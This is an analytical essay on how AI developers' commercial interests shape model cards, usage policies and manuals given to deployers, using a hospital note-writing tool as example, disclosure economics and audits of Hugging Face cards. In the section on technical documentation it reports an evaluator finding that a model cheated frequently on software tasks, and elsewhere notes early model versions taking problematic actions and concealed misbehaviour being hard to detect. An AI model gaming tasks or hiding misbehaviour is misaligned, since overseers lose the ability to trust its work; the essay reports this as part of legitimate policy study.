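# Conflicts of interest when AI developers write the usage guidance for deployers

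## Who writes the guidance that AI deployers receive

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence learn about it mostly from the companies that supply it. A hospital, school or bank rarely has staff who could test a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to write text of its own. It relies instead on the supplier's usage guidance, which includes a description of the system, test results, a list of forbidden uses, a manual and perhaps a course. The supplier earns money when the system sells, and being frank about its faults can reduce sales. To judge whether that interest affects which risks the guidance mentions, readers need to know which documents exist and who wrote them.

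### One purchase, four parties

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical note. The software firm that sells the tool pays a larger company for online access to a language model that the larger company trained. The larger company is the developer, the software firm is the integrator, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctors who check and sign the drafts are the users. Patients have none of these roles, but errors in the notes end up in their records.

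The hospital may receive, or find links to, the following documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Intended reader | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Developer | Researchers, integrators, the public | Usually nobody |
| Acceptable-use policy | Developer; the integrator may repeat it in its own terms | Every customer | Customers, by contract |
| Technical and prompting documentation | Developer | The integrator's engineers | Nobody, unless a contract refers to it |
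| Product documentation for the tool | Integrator | The hospital's managers and IT staff | The integrator, as far as the contract includes it |
| Instructions for use | The company that the law treats as the product's supplier | Deployer | The supplier, and in some cases the deployer |
| Training course | Integrator or developer | Doctors and other staff | Nobody by itself |

Nobody at the hospital wrote any of these documents, and neither did a patient, a regulator or a tester independent of both companies. However, a regulator may prescribe some of the headings, and the developer may summarise an outside tester's results.

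### Model cards and system cards

The model card began as a research proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, usually dated 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. They complained that people had found serious errors in commercial systems only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, discovered that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and the documentation of such products gave buyers little warning.

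The proposed card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Authors state under intended use what the model is for, who should use it and which uses are out of scope. The paper takes this idea from warning labels on food and toys. Under factors, they list conditions that could change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the recording equipment or the surroundings. They also explain any difference between the factors that matter and the ones they tested. The quantitative results follow the same breakdown, for single groups and for combinations. For the hospital's tool, this would mean reporting error rates by accent and by microphone rather than a single average. The ethical section covers who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how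 severe. If authors cannot work that out, they should write that they considered the harm and do not know.

Mitchell and colleagues did not require model cards to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted a basic outline of the training data where the data are secret. They wrote that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and doubted that standardisation would soon prevent misleading cards, whether intentional or not. They therefore wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

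"Model Cards for Model Reporting" has nine authors, eight of whom had Google email addresses. One of its two sample cards covers a detector of abusive comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The card describes how badly the first version handled comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which shows that developers can write candidly about their own products. Candour was easier in this case, however, because users had already noticed the fault and the card could also show a later version that performed better.

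A system card covers a whole product, while a model card covers one component. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines a system card as a disclosure about how an entire AI system, often several models working together, performs a specific task. The difference matters to the hospital because integrators add filters, connect databases and sometimes train the model further, while the developer's card describes the model before those changes. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which certain retrained variants were 21 times more likely than their original models to produce toxic content.

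Companies use the term "system card" for quite different things. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts 22 system cards from Meta that explain to ordinary readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term for long safety reports that accompany a new model. Google favours model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose for its Copilot products. Sidhpurwala and colleagues work at Red Hat, a business software company, and they complain, as integrators, that model cards do not give adopters enough information to judge risk in the system they are actually running.

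The safety reports have grown beyond the original idea. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected cybersecurity partners, has a contents list that runs to page 245. Its topics include weapons-related tests, cyber skills, the model's possible welfare and benchmark scores. The card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely, has 319 pages according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its successor, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers one model in two forms with different safeguards, so a hospital buying a tool would have to ask which form it contains.

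Besides being long, documentation can be hard for a hospital manager to understand. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation schemes and 22 empirical studies. In one experiment it describes, people without technical training used a model's documentation to assess the model's risks, and a significant share of them misidentified its basic purpose. Even accurate documentation can fail to inform deployers if it was written for researchers.

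Developers began publishing both kinds of card voluntarily, and neither is usually required. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, tells uploaders in its guide *Building a model card* that cards "are not a requirement". Some laws now require documentation for particular systems.

### Policies, manuals and courses

An acceptable-use policy is binding, but mainly on the customer. The developer lists what customers may not do and what they must do in sensitive settings, and customers accept these terms as a condition of access. According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's Usage Policy contains prohibitions and extra requirements for high-risk uses, and it applied even to the few partners who received that model. For the hospital, such a policy may be the only text from the developer that has consequences. It is still a poor guide to how a tool can fail, because its purpose is to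 assign responsibility for misuse. A note-writing tool can omit an allergy even when everyone follows the policy.

Technical and prompting documentation explains how to connect to the model, which settings exist and how to word instructions. The integrator's engineers read it, but doctors almost never do. Yet these details can change how a model behaves. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently when tested on software tasks, and believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often it cheats. If the integrator words its hidden instructions badly, the hospital gets a worse product and has no document that would explain why.

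Instructions for use are the information that must legally accompany a product. The EU AI Act, for example, requires them for systems it classes as high-risk. The law specifies which topics the instructions must cover, but the supplier writes the text.

A training course turns this guidance into habits, such as when to check a draft, what to correct, and which patients to exclude. It may be the only guidance most users receive, and whoever designs it decides how much time to spend on features and how much on errors. The course itself imposes no duties, but the hospital can require staff to attend it or to follow the rules it teaches.

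### Drafting and approval inside the company

Good-practice guides treat a model card as the work of several people. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work among three roles. The person who trained the model supplies technical specifications and results. A "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, ethicist, sociologist or rights advocate, fills in the sections on bias and risks. A project organiser describes the intended uses and handles updates. The template gives no task to sales or communications staff.

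Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms. One said that his organisation's ethics team had helped write the section on bias and risk, the only part of the model card that the developers had not written themselves. Another asked company lawyers how people might misuse his model, because he could only guess. A third needed a vice-president's approval before publishing a dataset. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every card so that readers "would know that we are not liable for anything".

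Interviewees also mentioned marketing. An employee of a start-up thought it was technically possible to measure bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but his company had put efficiency first because efficiency sells. Another was asked why his card had no detailed limitations and replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Seventeen interviews cannot show how common such reasoning is, and only two interviewees worked on foundation models, the large general models on which others build. But the interviewees had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

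The wider literature suggests neglect at least as much as deliberate calculation. In the studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, staff thought documentation did little for their chances of promotion, copied text from other systems when time was short, and found that their employers prioritised it mainly when a regulator or client asked. One ethnographic study concluded that business demands largely determined what an organisation documented, regardless of what its practitioners believed.

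Outsiders know more about who reviews test results at the largest developers than about who edits the published text. Anthropic includes an account of its release decision in every system card. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of tests under the company's framework for severe risks. Neither statement establishes who has the authority to remove passages from the text.

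METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes an approval process that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it, because the evaluation drew on confidential information. METR believed the review was about confidentiality, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Since an outside body's text received this review, a company's own cards probably get at least as much attention from the same departments, though this is an inference.

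An allegation about research papers suggests the same thing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings from its economists, and that at least two employees had left over it. The allegation concerns economic research rather than usage guidance, and it rests on what people reportedly told journalists. The role of sales staff in drafting cards or manuals is not public.

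### What a conflict of interest is

In the usual definition, which comes from medical ethics, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could unduly influence a judgment that someone owes to others about a primary interest. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's health, and the secondary interest may be a fee from a drug company. For a developer that writes usage guidance, the primary interest is that deployers get an accurate and sufficient account of what the system does and where it fails. The obvious secondary interest is sales, and others are keeping information from competitors and avoiding lawsuits. Concern about lawsuits can lead a developer to write more warnings and vaguer ones, as the pasted disclaimer suggests. These interests are legitimate, and the concern is only that they may influence the developer's judgment about what to tell deployers.

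Saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of misconduct, such as knowingly concealing a danger, which needs its own evidence. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict from the start, even if she goes on to rule correctly. People can also be influenced by a conflict without noticing. The interviewee who saw no reason to share weaknesses also explained his card by saying he thought everyone understands that language models are unpredictable. An observer cannot tell which of the two reasons led him to leave out the limitations, and perhaps he could not have told either.

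Disclosure is the mildest remedy. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, discuss disclosure recommendations from Partnership on AI. According to a note above their article, one of them works for that organisation and the other has it as a client. Their central point, that individual users and enterprise deployers need different information, may be right, but readers who have seen the note can decide how far to check it. Similarly, the first line of Mitchell and colleagues' model card names the developer partly so that readers can infer potential conflicts of interest. In the hospital's case, everybody already knows that the seller wrote the guidance, but this does not supply the missing facts.

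### Why developers write it anyway

The best argument for having developers write the guidance is that only they have the evidence. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reports on some of them, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards and early versions that took problematic actions during internal use. An outsider who has only the finished model cannot repeat those observations. Winecoff and Bogen likewise point out that examining a system cannot reveal how people labelled the data or which reviews took place, and that these details are hard to reconstruct later if no one recorded them at the time.

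Developers that host their own models can also see how people use them. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. No hospital or university could have compiled such a report. Even METR depended on OpenAI for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning text and reports of internal incidents. It thinks some important questions about concealed misbehaviour cannot be settled without deep access to a company's internal systems.

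All of this shows that the facts must come from the developer, but not that the developer should also choose which facts appear or summarise other people's findings. A day after releasing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. The correction was prompt and public, and readers needed it because Anthropic had described the findings in its own words.

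The developer also lacks the hospital's knowledge of the place where the tool will run. Winecoff and Bogen warn that companies far from the point of use often struggle to describe the risks that arise there. A language-model company may know precisely how its model scores on medical exam questions but not know that the hospital's consulting rooms are noisy or that its doctors sign notes in batches at the end of a shift.

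### General-purpose models and the developer's position

Earlier machine-learning products mostly did one job, and a single organisation often built and ran them. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had previously worked on a model that detected empathy in text, and he could say what it was for. With a large language model, he said, "You can't specifically say it should be used for this purpose." Because the developer can no longer list the uses, a deployer can no longer assume that anyone has tested the model for the deployer's particular use.

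Training a leading model takes concentrated data and computing power, so the companies downstream depend on a few suppliers. On this point, Tang and colleagues draw on Burkhardt and Rieder, who describe a shift from independent development to dependence on someone else's infrastructure. Winecoff and Bogen note that a team adapting a colleague's model inside the same company can ask about anything the documentation leaves unclear, but that asking is harder and sometimes impossible when the model comes from another company. The hospital is one step further from the developer, because the integrator is between them.

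Developers have used their freedom to decide what to disclose. NTIA records that Meta broke down the training data by source in the card for its first LLaMA model, with 67 per cent from one web collection, but mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data in the card for LLaMA 2. OpenAI declined to give details of GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. NTIA observed that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it.

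Customers with leverage get more evidence of how well a model performs. The start-up employee in Tang and colleagues' study said that models built for a particular customer need much more extensive evaluation, to prove they perform well in the uses that customer cares about. The company reports standard benchmarks for its openly released models and tells users to check quality again in their own setting. A hospital that buys a note-writing tool from an integrator has a contract with the integrator, not with the company that trained the model, so it is likely to get only the standard benchmarks for that model.

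## What economics and law predict about self-written warnings

A hospital that receives only standard benchmark scores for its note-writing tool might take the absence of other figures as a bad sign. If the tool almost never dropped an allergy from a note, the seller would presumably advertise that. Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s. Under certain conditions, it pushes sellers to reveal everything they know, even when no law requires it. Usage guidance for AI meets few of those conditions, and the unmet ones suggest what developers will tend to leave out.

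### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the exact number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most reason to mislead.

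Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or withhold each one. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything. The model depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom acknowledged, that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

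Suppose four developers know that their tools fail 1, 5, 18 and 20 per cent of the time. Deployers pay 100, less 3 for each percentage point of failure they expect, so fully informed deployers would pay 97, 85, 46 and 40. If all four developers stay silent, deployers expect the average rate of 11 per cent and pay 67 for any of the tools. The developers at 1 and 5 per cent can get more by publishing their rates, so they publish. Deployers now know that a silent developer's rate is 18 or 20 per cent, so they expect 19 per cent and pay 43. The 18 per cent developer can get 46 by publishing, so it publishes too, in a process economists call unravelling. The 20 per cent developer then gets 40 whether or not it publishes, because deployers can infer its rate from its silence.

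In practice, voluntary disclosure often stops earlier than theory predicts. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind that prediction, including that quality has a single dimension, sellers know their own quality and disclosure is free. They note that restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulators required it.

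### When publishing costs money

Publishing a failure rate can hurt a developer in ways besides lowering its price. A competitor or a claimant's lawyer may quote the figure. Customers may also expect the same figure for the next model, which could do worse. Jovanovic, in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, studied sellers who face disclosure costs of this kind.

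If publishing costs each developer 10 in legal exposure and lost sales, the developers at 1 and 5 per cent still publish and keep 87 and 75. The 18 per cent developer would keep only 36, so it stays silent along with the 20 per cent developer, and both receive 43. A developer publishes only if its tool is worth at least the price of a silent developer's tool plus the cost of publishing. Here that total is 53, so only developers with a failure rate of at most 15.7 per cent publish. Any cost above 6 would silence the 18 per cent developer, because publishing would leave it with less than 40, the price of the worst tool.

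The more it costs a seller to disclose news, the better the news must be before the seller publishes it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) attributes this result to Verrecchia, along with a later finding that sellers are less likely to withhold precise information because withholding it hurts them more. A developer that has measured its failures only roughly therefore loses less by keeping quiet than one that has measured them precisely.

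In this example, 43 is the right price for a tool that may be worth 46 or 40, so deployers do not overpay on average, but they cannot tell the two tools apart. Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure. The example shows how disclosure can be wasteful. Deployers pay 268 for the four tools whether or not anyone publishes, so the 20 that two developers spend on publishing only changes who gets the money. But besides setting a price, a hospital can use a failure rate to decide whether to tell doctors to check allergies or to keep the tool out of the emergency department, and the patients who benefit are not parties to the sale. Jovanovic advised care with his results, which seem to depend on the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their products.

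Disclosure costs do not always keep sellers silent. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that when silent sellers might include disastrous ones, buyers may pay silent sellers so little that the others would rather bear the cost of disclosing. If the worst tool failed 30 per cent of the time instead of 20, a silent pair would receive 28 each, so the developer whose tool fails 18 per cent of the time would prefer to publish and keep 36. Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost differ between firms in ways that outsiders cannot see. This helps to explain why company managers often volunteer bad news in earnings forecasts, which could not happen in the older models. A frank passage in a system card therefore does not prove that commercial interest played no part, because that particular admission may have cost the developer little.

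A seller can stay silent even when publishing is free, as long as it might not know the answer. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985. Suppose deployers believe that half of all developers have never measured their failure rates. A silent developer may then be untested, with an expected rate of 11 per cent, or it may have tested and found a rate of 18 or 20 per cent. Deployers can't tell which, so they weigh the possibilities, expect a rate of 13.7 per cent and pay 59.

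### When nobody can check the claim

In the cases so far, buyers could verify whatever a seller published. A hospital cannot verify that a tool is "clinically reliable", and it would struggle to repeat a developer's internal tests. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied messages that the receiver cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. In their model, the informed side ends up reporting only the broad category that the truth falls into.

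In a simple example, a tool's failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, and a hospital matches its checking to the rate it expects. The developer wants the hospital to check as if the rate were 2 points lower, because checking uses up the time that the tool saves. The hospital can't rely on an exact figure, since a developer whose tool fails 12 per cent of the time would claim 10. Two categories can work, "low" for rates up to 14 per cent and "high" for the rest. The hospital then plans for the midpoint of the category it is given, which is 7 per cent for "low" and 17 for "high". If the true rate is exactly 14, the developer would like the hospital to plan for 12, which is equally far from both midpoints, so no developer gains by naming the wrong category. If the developer wanted the hospital to check as if the rate were 5 or more points lower, even two categories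 would not work, and the hospital would learn nothing from the developer's warning.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and that talk is useless when their interests are directly opposed. Developers and hospitals are somewhere in between, since both suffer if the tool harms a patient but only the developer earns from the sale. Many claims in usage guidance are also partly checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. A benchmark score is nearer the verifiable end, because an outside laboratory with access and money can rerun the test.

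Grossman proposed warranties as a solution when buyers cannot verify quality but can observe breakdowns. A seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will distrust any seller who offers less than full coverage. But he assumed that buyers do not affect how often the product fails. A hospital affects the error rate through its microphones and how carefully its doctors read the drafts. A developer therefore has an honest reason to refuse to pay for every error, and a hospital can infer little about quality from the refusal.

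### When deployers read silence charitably

Unravelling also requires buyers to assume the worst about developers who stay silent. If deployers instead assume that a silent developer has the average failure rate of 11 per cent, the developers with failure rates of 18 and 20 per cent receive 67 for tools worth 46 and 40, so they stay silent even if publishing is free. The table shows what each developer keeps after any cost of publishing.

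| Failure rate | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 10 | Half of developers never tested | Deployers assume the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 87 | 97 | 97 |
| 5% | 85 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| 18% | 46 | 43, silent | 59, silent | 67, silent |
| 20% | 40 | 43, silent | 59, silent | 67, silent |

The last two columns assume that publishing is free, and the "never tested" column shows only developers that did test. Deployers overpay on average only in the last column, by 24 for each tool whose developer stays silent.

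People are often too trusting when information is withheld from them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experimental game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, so they knew roughly what they would gain by staying silent. A hospital that buys a note-writing tool every few years, and seldom hears about the errors its doctors miss, gets little of the feedback that would make it more sceptical.

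A whole industry may keep quiet if buyers do not know how bad its products can be. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where even makers of less harmful brands were reluctant to disclose long-term harm because doing so would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. The seller of the most accurate note-writing tool could have the same reason to keep quiet if hospitals do not yet know that such tools invent sentences.

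Sellers also benefit when buyers have limited attention. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. A sceptical buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported, but still does not learn what was left out. *GardenBench* (2026), which proposes a daily test of language models, describes a similar practice among AI developers, who can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave weaker results undisclosed.

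*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for particular benchmarks or report scores strategically. It compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their capabilities on other benchmarks. This is evidence against large distortions in capability scores. But a benchmark counted as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so the method could miss a company that omits a test its rivals publish. The result also doesn't show whether developers are selective about which measures of risk they report.

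### How liability pulls both ways

Legal exposure was a reason not to publish in the example, but staying silent can also create it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which inadequate instructions or warnings can make a product defective. In a typical failure-to-warn claim, the injured person must show that the seller knew or should have known of the danger, that the warning was inadequate, and that a better one would have prevented the harm.

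In the United States, it is still unclear how far this law applies to AI. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), courts have no settled product-liability doctrine for the failures of AI legal-research tools, although failure-to-warn theories are beginning to be applied to other algorithmic systems. The paper argues that fabricated output can follow predictably from a model's design and inputs. If courts agree, a developer could hardly claim it had no reason to expect fabrication. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the European Union's recent Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product.

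A seller who fears such claims has reason to mention every danger it can think of. An extra warning costs almost nothing to print, and an injured person can nearly always name one that was missing. Grossman described how this happens under securities law. Buyers who lose money can sue over an undisclosed fact and search the seller's records, so sellers disclose an enormous amount in advance. Readers must then work to find what matters, and the disclosures may become too noisy to reveal quality. He told readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with extreme caution, since it covered only costless disclosure. He also accepted that such laws may help buyers who don't know what to ask. A hospital new to note-writing tools, for example, may not think to ask about allergies.

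A specific admission carries a different risk. Suppose a developer writes that its tool omits allergies from 2 per cent of notes when more than two people are speaking. This helps the hospital, but it also gives a lawyer a figure and proof that the developer knew about the fault, and it raises the question of why the developer did not fix it before selling the tool. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on their openness, argues that capability results help AI developers sell models, while reporting risks could increase their liability and the likelihood of lawsuits. This explanation comes from the Index, not from the companies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which are rules that would shield companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting a risk.

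Omitting a known fault from the guidance may give a developer little protection if a court later sees its files. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer's own logs and risk assessments are evidence of what it could foresee and create a duty to act. It compares them to radio receivers, whose availability obliged tugboat operators to listen for weather warnings regardless of industry custom. A developer that accepted this argument would have less reason to hide a fault it had recorded, but might also have less reason to look for others.

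A sentence such as "outputs may contain errors and users should review them" eases both worries. It covers almost any error without admitting a specific one, though a court may still find it too general to be adequate. It also gives the deployer the job of reviewing outputs, so if a doctor signs a note that omits an allergy, the developer can point to that instruction. The Transparency Index notes that terms of use set out how liability is divided among developers, deployers and users, and that disclosing them helps a developer defend itself in court. Mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* shifted some of the blame from the AI system to its user, so the instruction may influence a jury as well as a judge.

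### Reputation and repeat sales

The models of Grossman and Milgrom concern a single sale, but most developers hope to sell again. In Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect from future sales. Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989) presents a simpler version of this model.

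The same reasoning applies to candour. When deployers assume the best of a developer that gives no warning, the 20 per cent developer gains 27 on each sale by staying silent. If discovery would cost it 60 in lost renewals, silence is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 45 per cent. A developer with a large business to protect may therefore warn about faults that customers will soon notice anyway, such as slow responses or poor handling of accents.

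Reputation is a weaker check on developers when customers cannot trace a failure to its source. Dranove and Jin stress this limit for cars and hospitals. If a note omits an allergy, the cause could be the model, the integrator's instructions or a doctor who spoke unclearly. Some failures go unnoticed because nobody compares the note with what the patient said. Changing suppliers also takes money and retraining, so a disappointed hospital may stay.

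### What the theory predicts for usage guidance

Taken together, the models and the law give five predictions.

1. Developers omit specific failures that they know about, especially those that would put off buyers or help a claimant and that users are unlikely to discover. Cards that routinely give rates and conditions for such failures would count against this.
2. General warnings multiply. Guidance should grow longer and name more kinds of harm without telling a deployer how often each occurs or in what circumstances.
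3. Developers choose favourable measures. Published figures should be accurate but flattering, and outsiders who pick their own tests should tend to find worse results.
4. Duties move to deployers. Guidance should ask customers to review, test and supervise, including in matters where the developer has better information.
5. Disclosure improves where buyers can check it and punish omissions. Large customers should learn more than small ones, and guidance should become more specific where outsiders test products or regulators enforce detailed rules.

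Checking a developer's claims does not always require a new test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to make their systems look good, but argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the model card has to be consistent with the acceptable-use policy and the licence. A reader who finds a use forbidden in the policy but no related weakness in the card can at least ask about the discrepancy.

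### Other reasons why a risk may be missing

A missing warning is weak evidence of commercial influence on its own, because honest developers also leave things out. Commercial interest should produce guidance that omits bad news but includes good news that was equally easy to obtain, while other causes should produce different patterns.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over commercial interest |
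|---|---|
| Ignorance: nobody at the developer knew of the failure | Internal records and reports to other readers do not mention it, and the developer had looked for unwelcome results as hard as for welcome ones |
| Cost of testing: finding out was too expensive | Cheap tests appear even when the results are bad, and expensive ones are absent even when the results would probably flatter |
| Unforeseeable use: the deployer did something nobody expected | The gap concerns an unusual use, while the guidance is specific about uses that the developer advertises |
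| Lack of time: staff rushed the document | Harmless and favourable details are missing too, and the developer fills the gaps soon after release |

Some gaps do look like neglect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), an audit of how developers report chemical and biological tests, suggests that developers left items out either because they did not think them important or because of some practical constraint. Developers could have found some of the missing details, such as the number of questions in a benchmark, in the benchmark's original paper. A seller gains very little by leaving out a fact that is easy to find and harmless to disclose, so lack of time or attention is the more likely cause.

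Ignorance is harder to judge, because a developer can choose it. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical result that sellers who must publish whatever they find may investigate less. A drug company, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. Lack of time can also hide a choice. One start-up in Tang and colleagues' interviews put efficiency ahead of measuring bias because efficiency sells. The test budget is therefore better evidence of whether a developer chose ignorance than the finished card is. A company that runs hundreds of capability tests and no test for omitted allergies may truly not know its omission rate, but commercial interest could still explain why.

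Internal documents would show in many cases why a developer left a failure out of its guidance, but outsiders seldom see them. The next best evidence is what the same company told someone else at about the same time. If a developer described a failure to its investors but left it out of the guidance for hospitals, it knew about the failure, had already paid to find it and had taken the time to write it down.

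## What audits of model cards and system cards find missing

Researchers audit model cards and system cards by comparing them with a list of facts they should contain. These audits can show that a fact is missing but not why, because outsiders seldom see what a developer knew. The developer may have omitted the fact to help sell the model, but it may also have been unaware of it or written the card in haste. Audits can still test whether developers' warnings are as general as the theory predicts, and show which subjects developers rarely mention.

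### Nearly half a million cards

The largest audit covers Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected every model card on the site in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Model repositories | 765,973 |
| Repositories with a model card | 461,181 |
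| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 |
| Cards whose risk section had any substance | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing duplicate risk text | 2,672 |

About 85 per cent of the risk sections had no substance. In 52,983 of them the uploader had left Hugging Face's template unfilled, and most of the others referred readers to the card of a related model. Only about one card in 48 contained any information about risk. The share of cards with a risk section had also fallen, from 17 per cent in a 2022 snapshot to 14 per cent. Rao and colleagues suspect this is because many newer models are retrained versions of older ones, and their uploaders reuse the older models' risk sections.

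The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to extract each risk as a short phrase and sort the phrases into seven categories. In samples of 50, its results matched those of human readers 90 per cent of the time for extraction and 84 per cent for sorting. The researchers then merged overlapping entries by hand, leaving a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

Some entries are precise enough to act on, such as warnings that a model had trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), particular dialects or compressed images. Many others are as vague as "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". Developers also often told deployers not to use a model for medical or legal decisions without human oversight and further testing. Both the vague warnings and the shifting of duties to deployers match the predictions about sellers. But most people who upload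 models to Hugging Face are not selling anything, so commercial interest can't be the only reason for writing this way.

Rao and colleagues then compared the cards with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports, contained 869 incidents in January 2025. The table shows each category's share of the risks or incidents in each source.

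| Kind of risk | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, disinformation and other malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The rest of the developers' mentions concerned bias and toxic content (44 per cent) and technical failures (37 per cent). These categories account for 27 and 24 per cent of the incidents, so developers write mostly about problems behind about half of the recorded incidents. Malicious use is the category they mention least relative to its share of incidents. It is an odd subject for a seller to avoid, since a warning about criminals puts the blame on someone else. Rao and colleagues think that developers find it hard to anticipate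 what people will do with a model, which seems a more likely explanation here than concealment.

For a hospital using a note-writing tool, overreliance is the most important risk category. It includes doctors signing drafts without reading them. Developers mention risks of this kind about six times in a thousand.

These percentages need careful interpretation. Each column adds up to 100, so a developer who writes a lot about bias lowers the share of every other topic. The developers' column includes duplicates, so a paragraph that a thousand uploaders pasted counts a thousand times. The incident database depends on what journalists notice, and they are more likely to notice a deepfake scam than an allergy missing from a patient's record. It also covers products unlike a language model, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray.

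### Hobbyists and leaderboards

Totals for the whole of Hugging Face are weak evidence about companies, because individuals upload most of the models. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, counted 456,545 usable models on the site in June 2024 and found that individuals had contributed 87.57 per cent of them. Only 5.46 per cent of the models had any application built on them, and developers had documented risks for 2.2 per cent, almost the same share as in Rao and colleagues' count. A student who uploads a retrained model has no sales to protect, no lawyers and hardly any budget for testing, so the student's blank template can't explain why a company that has all three leaves something out.

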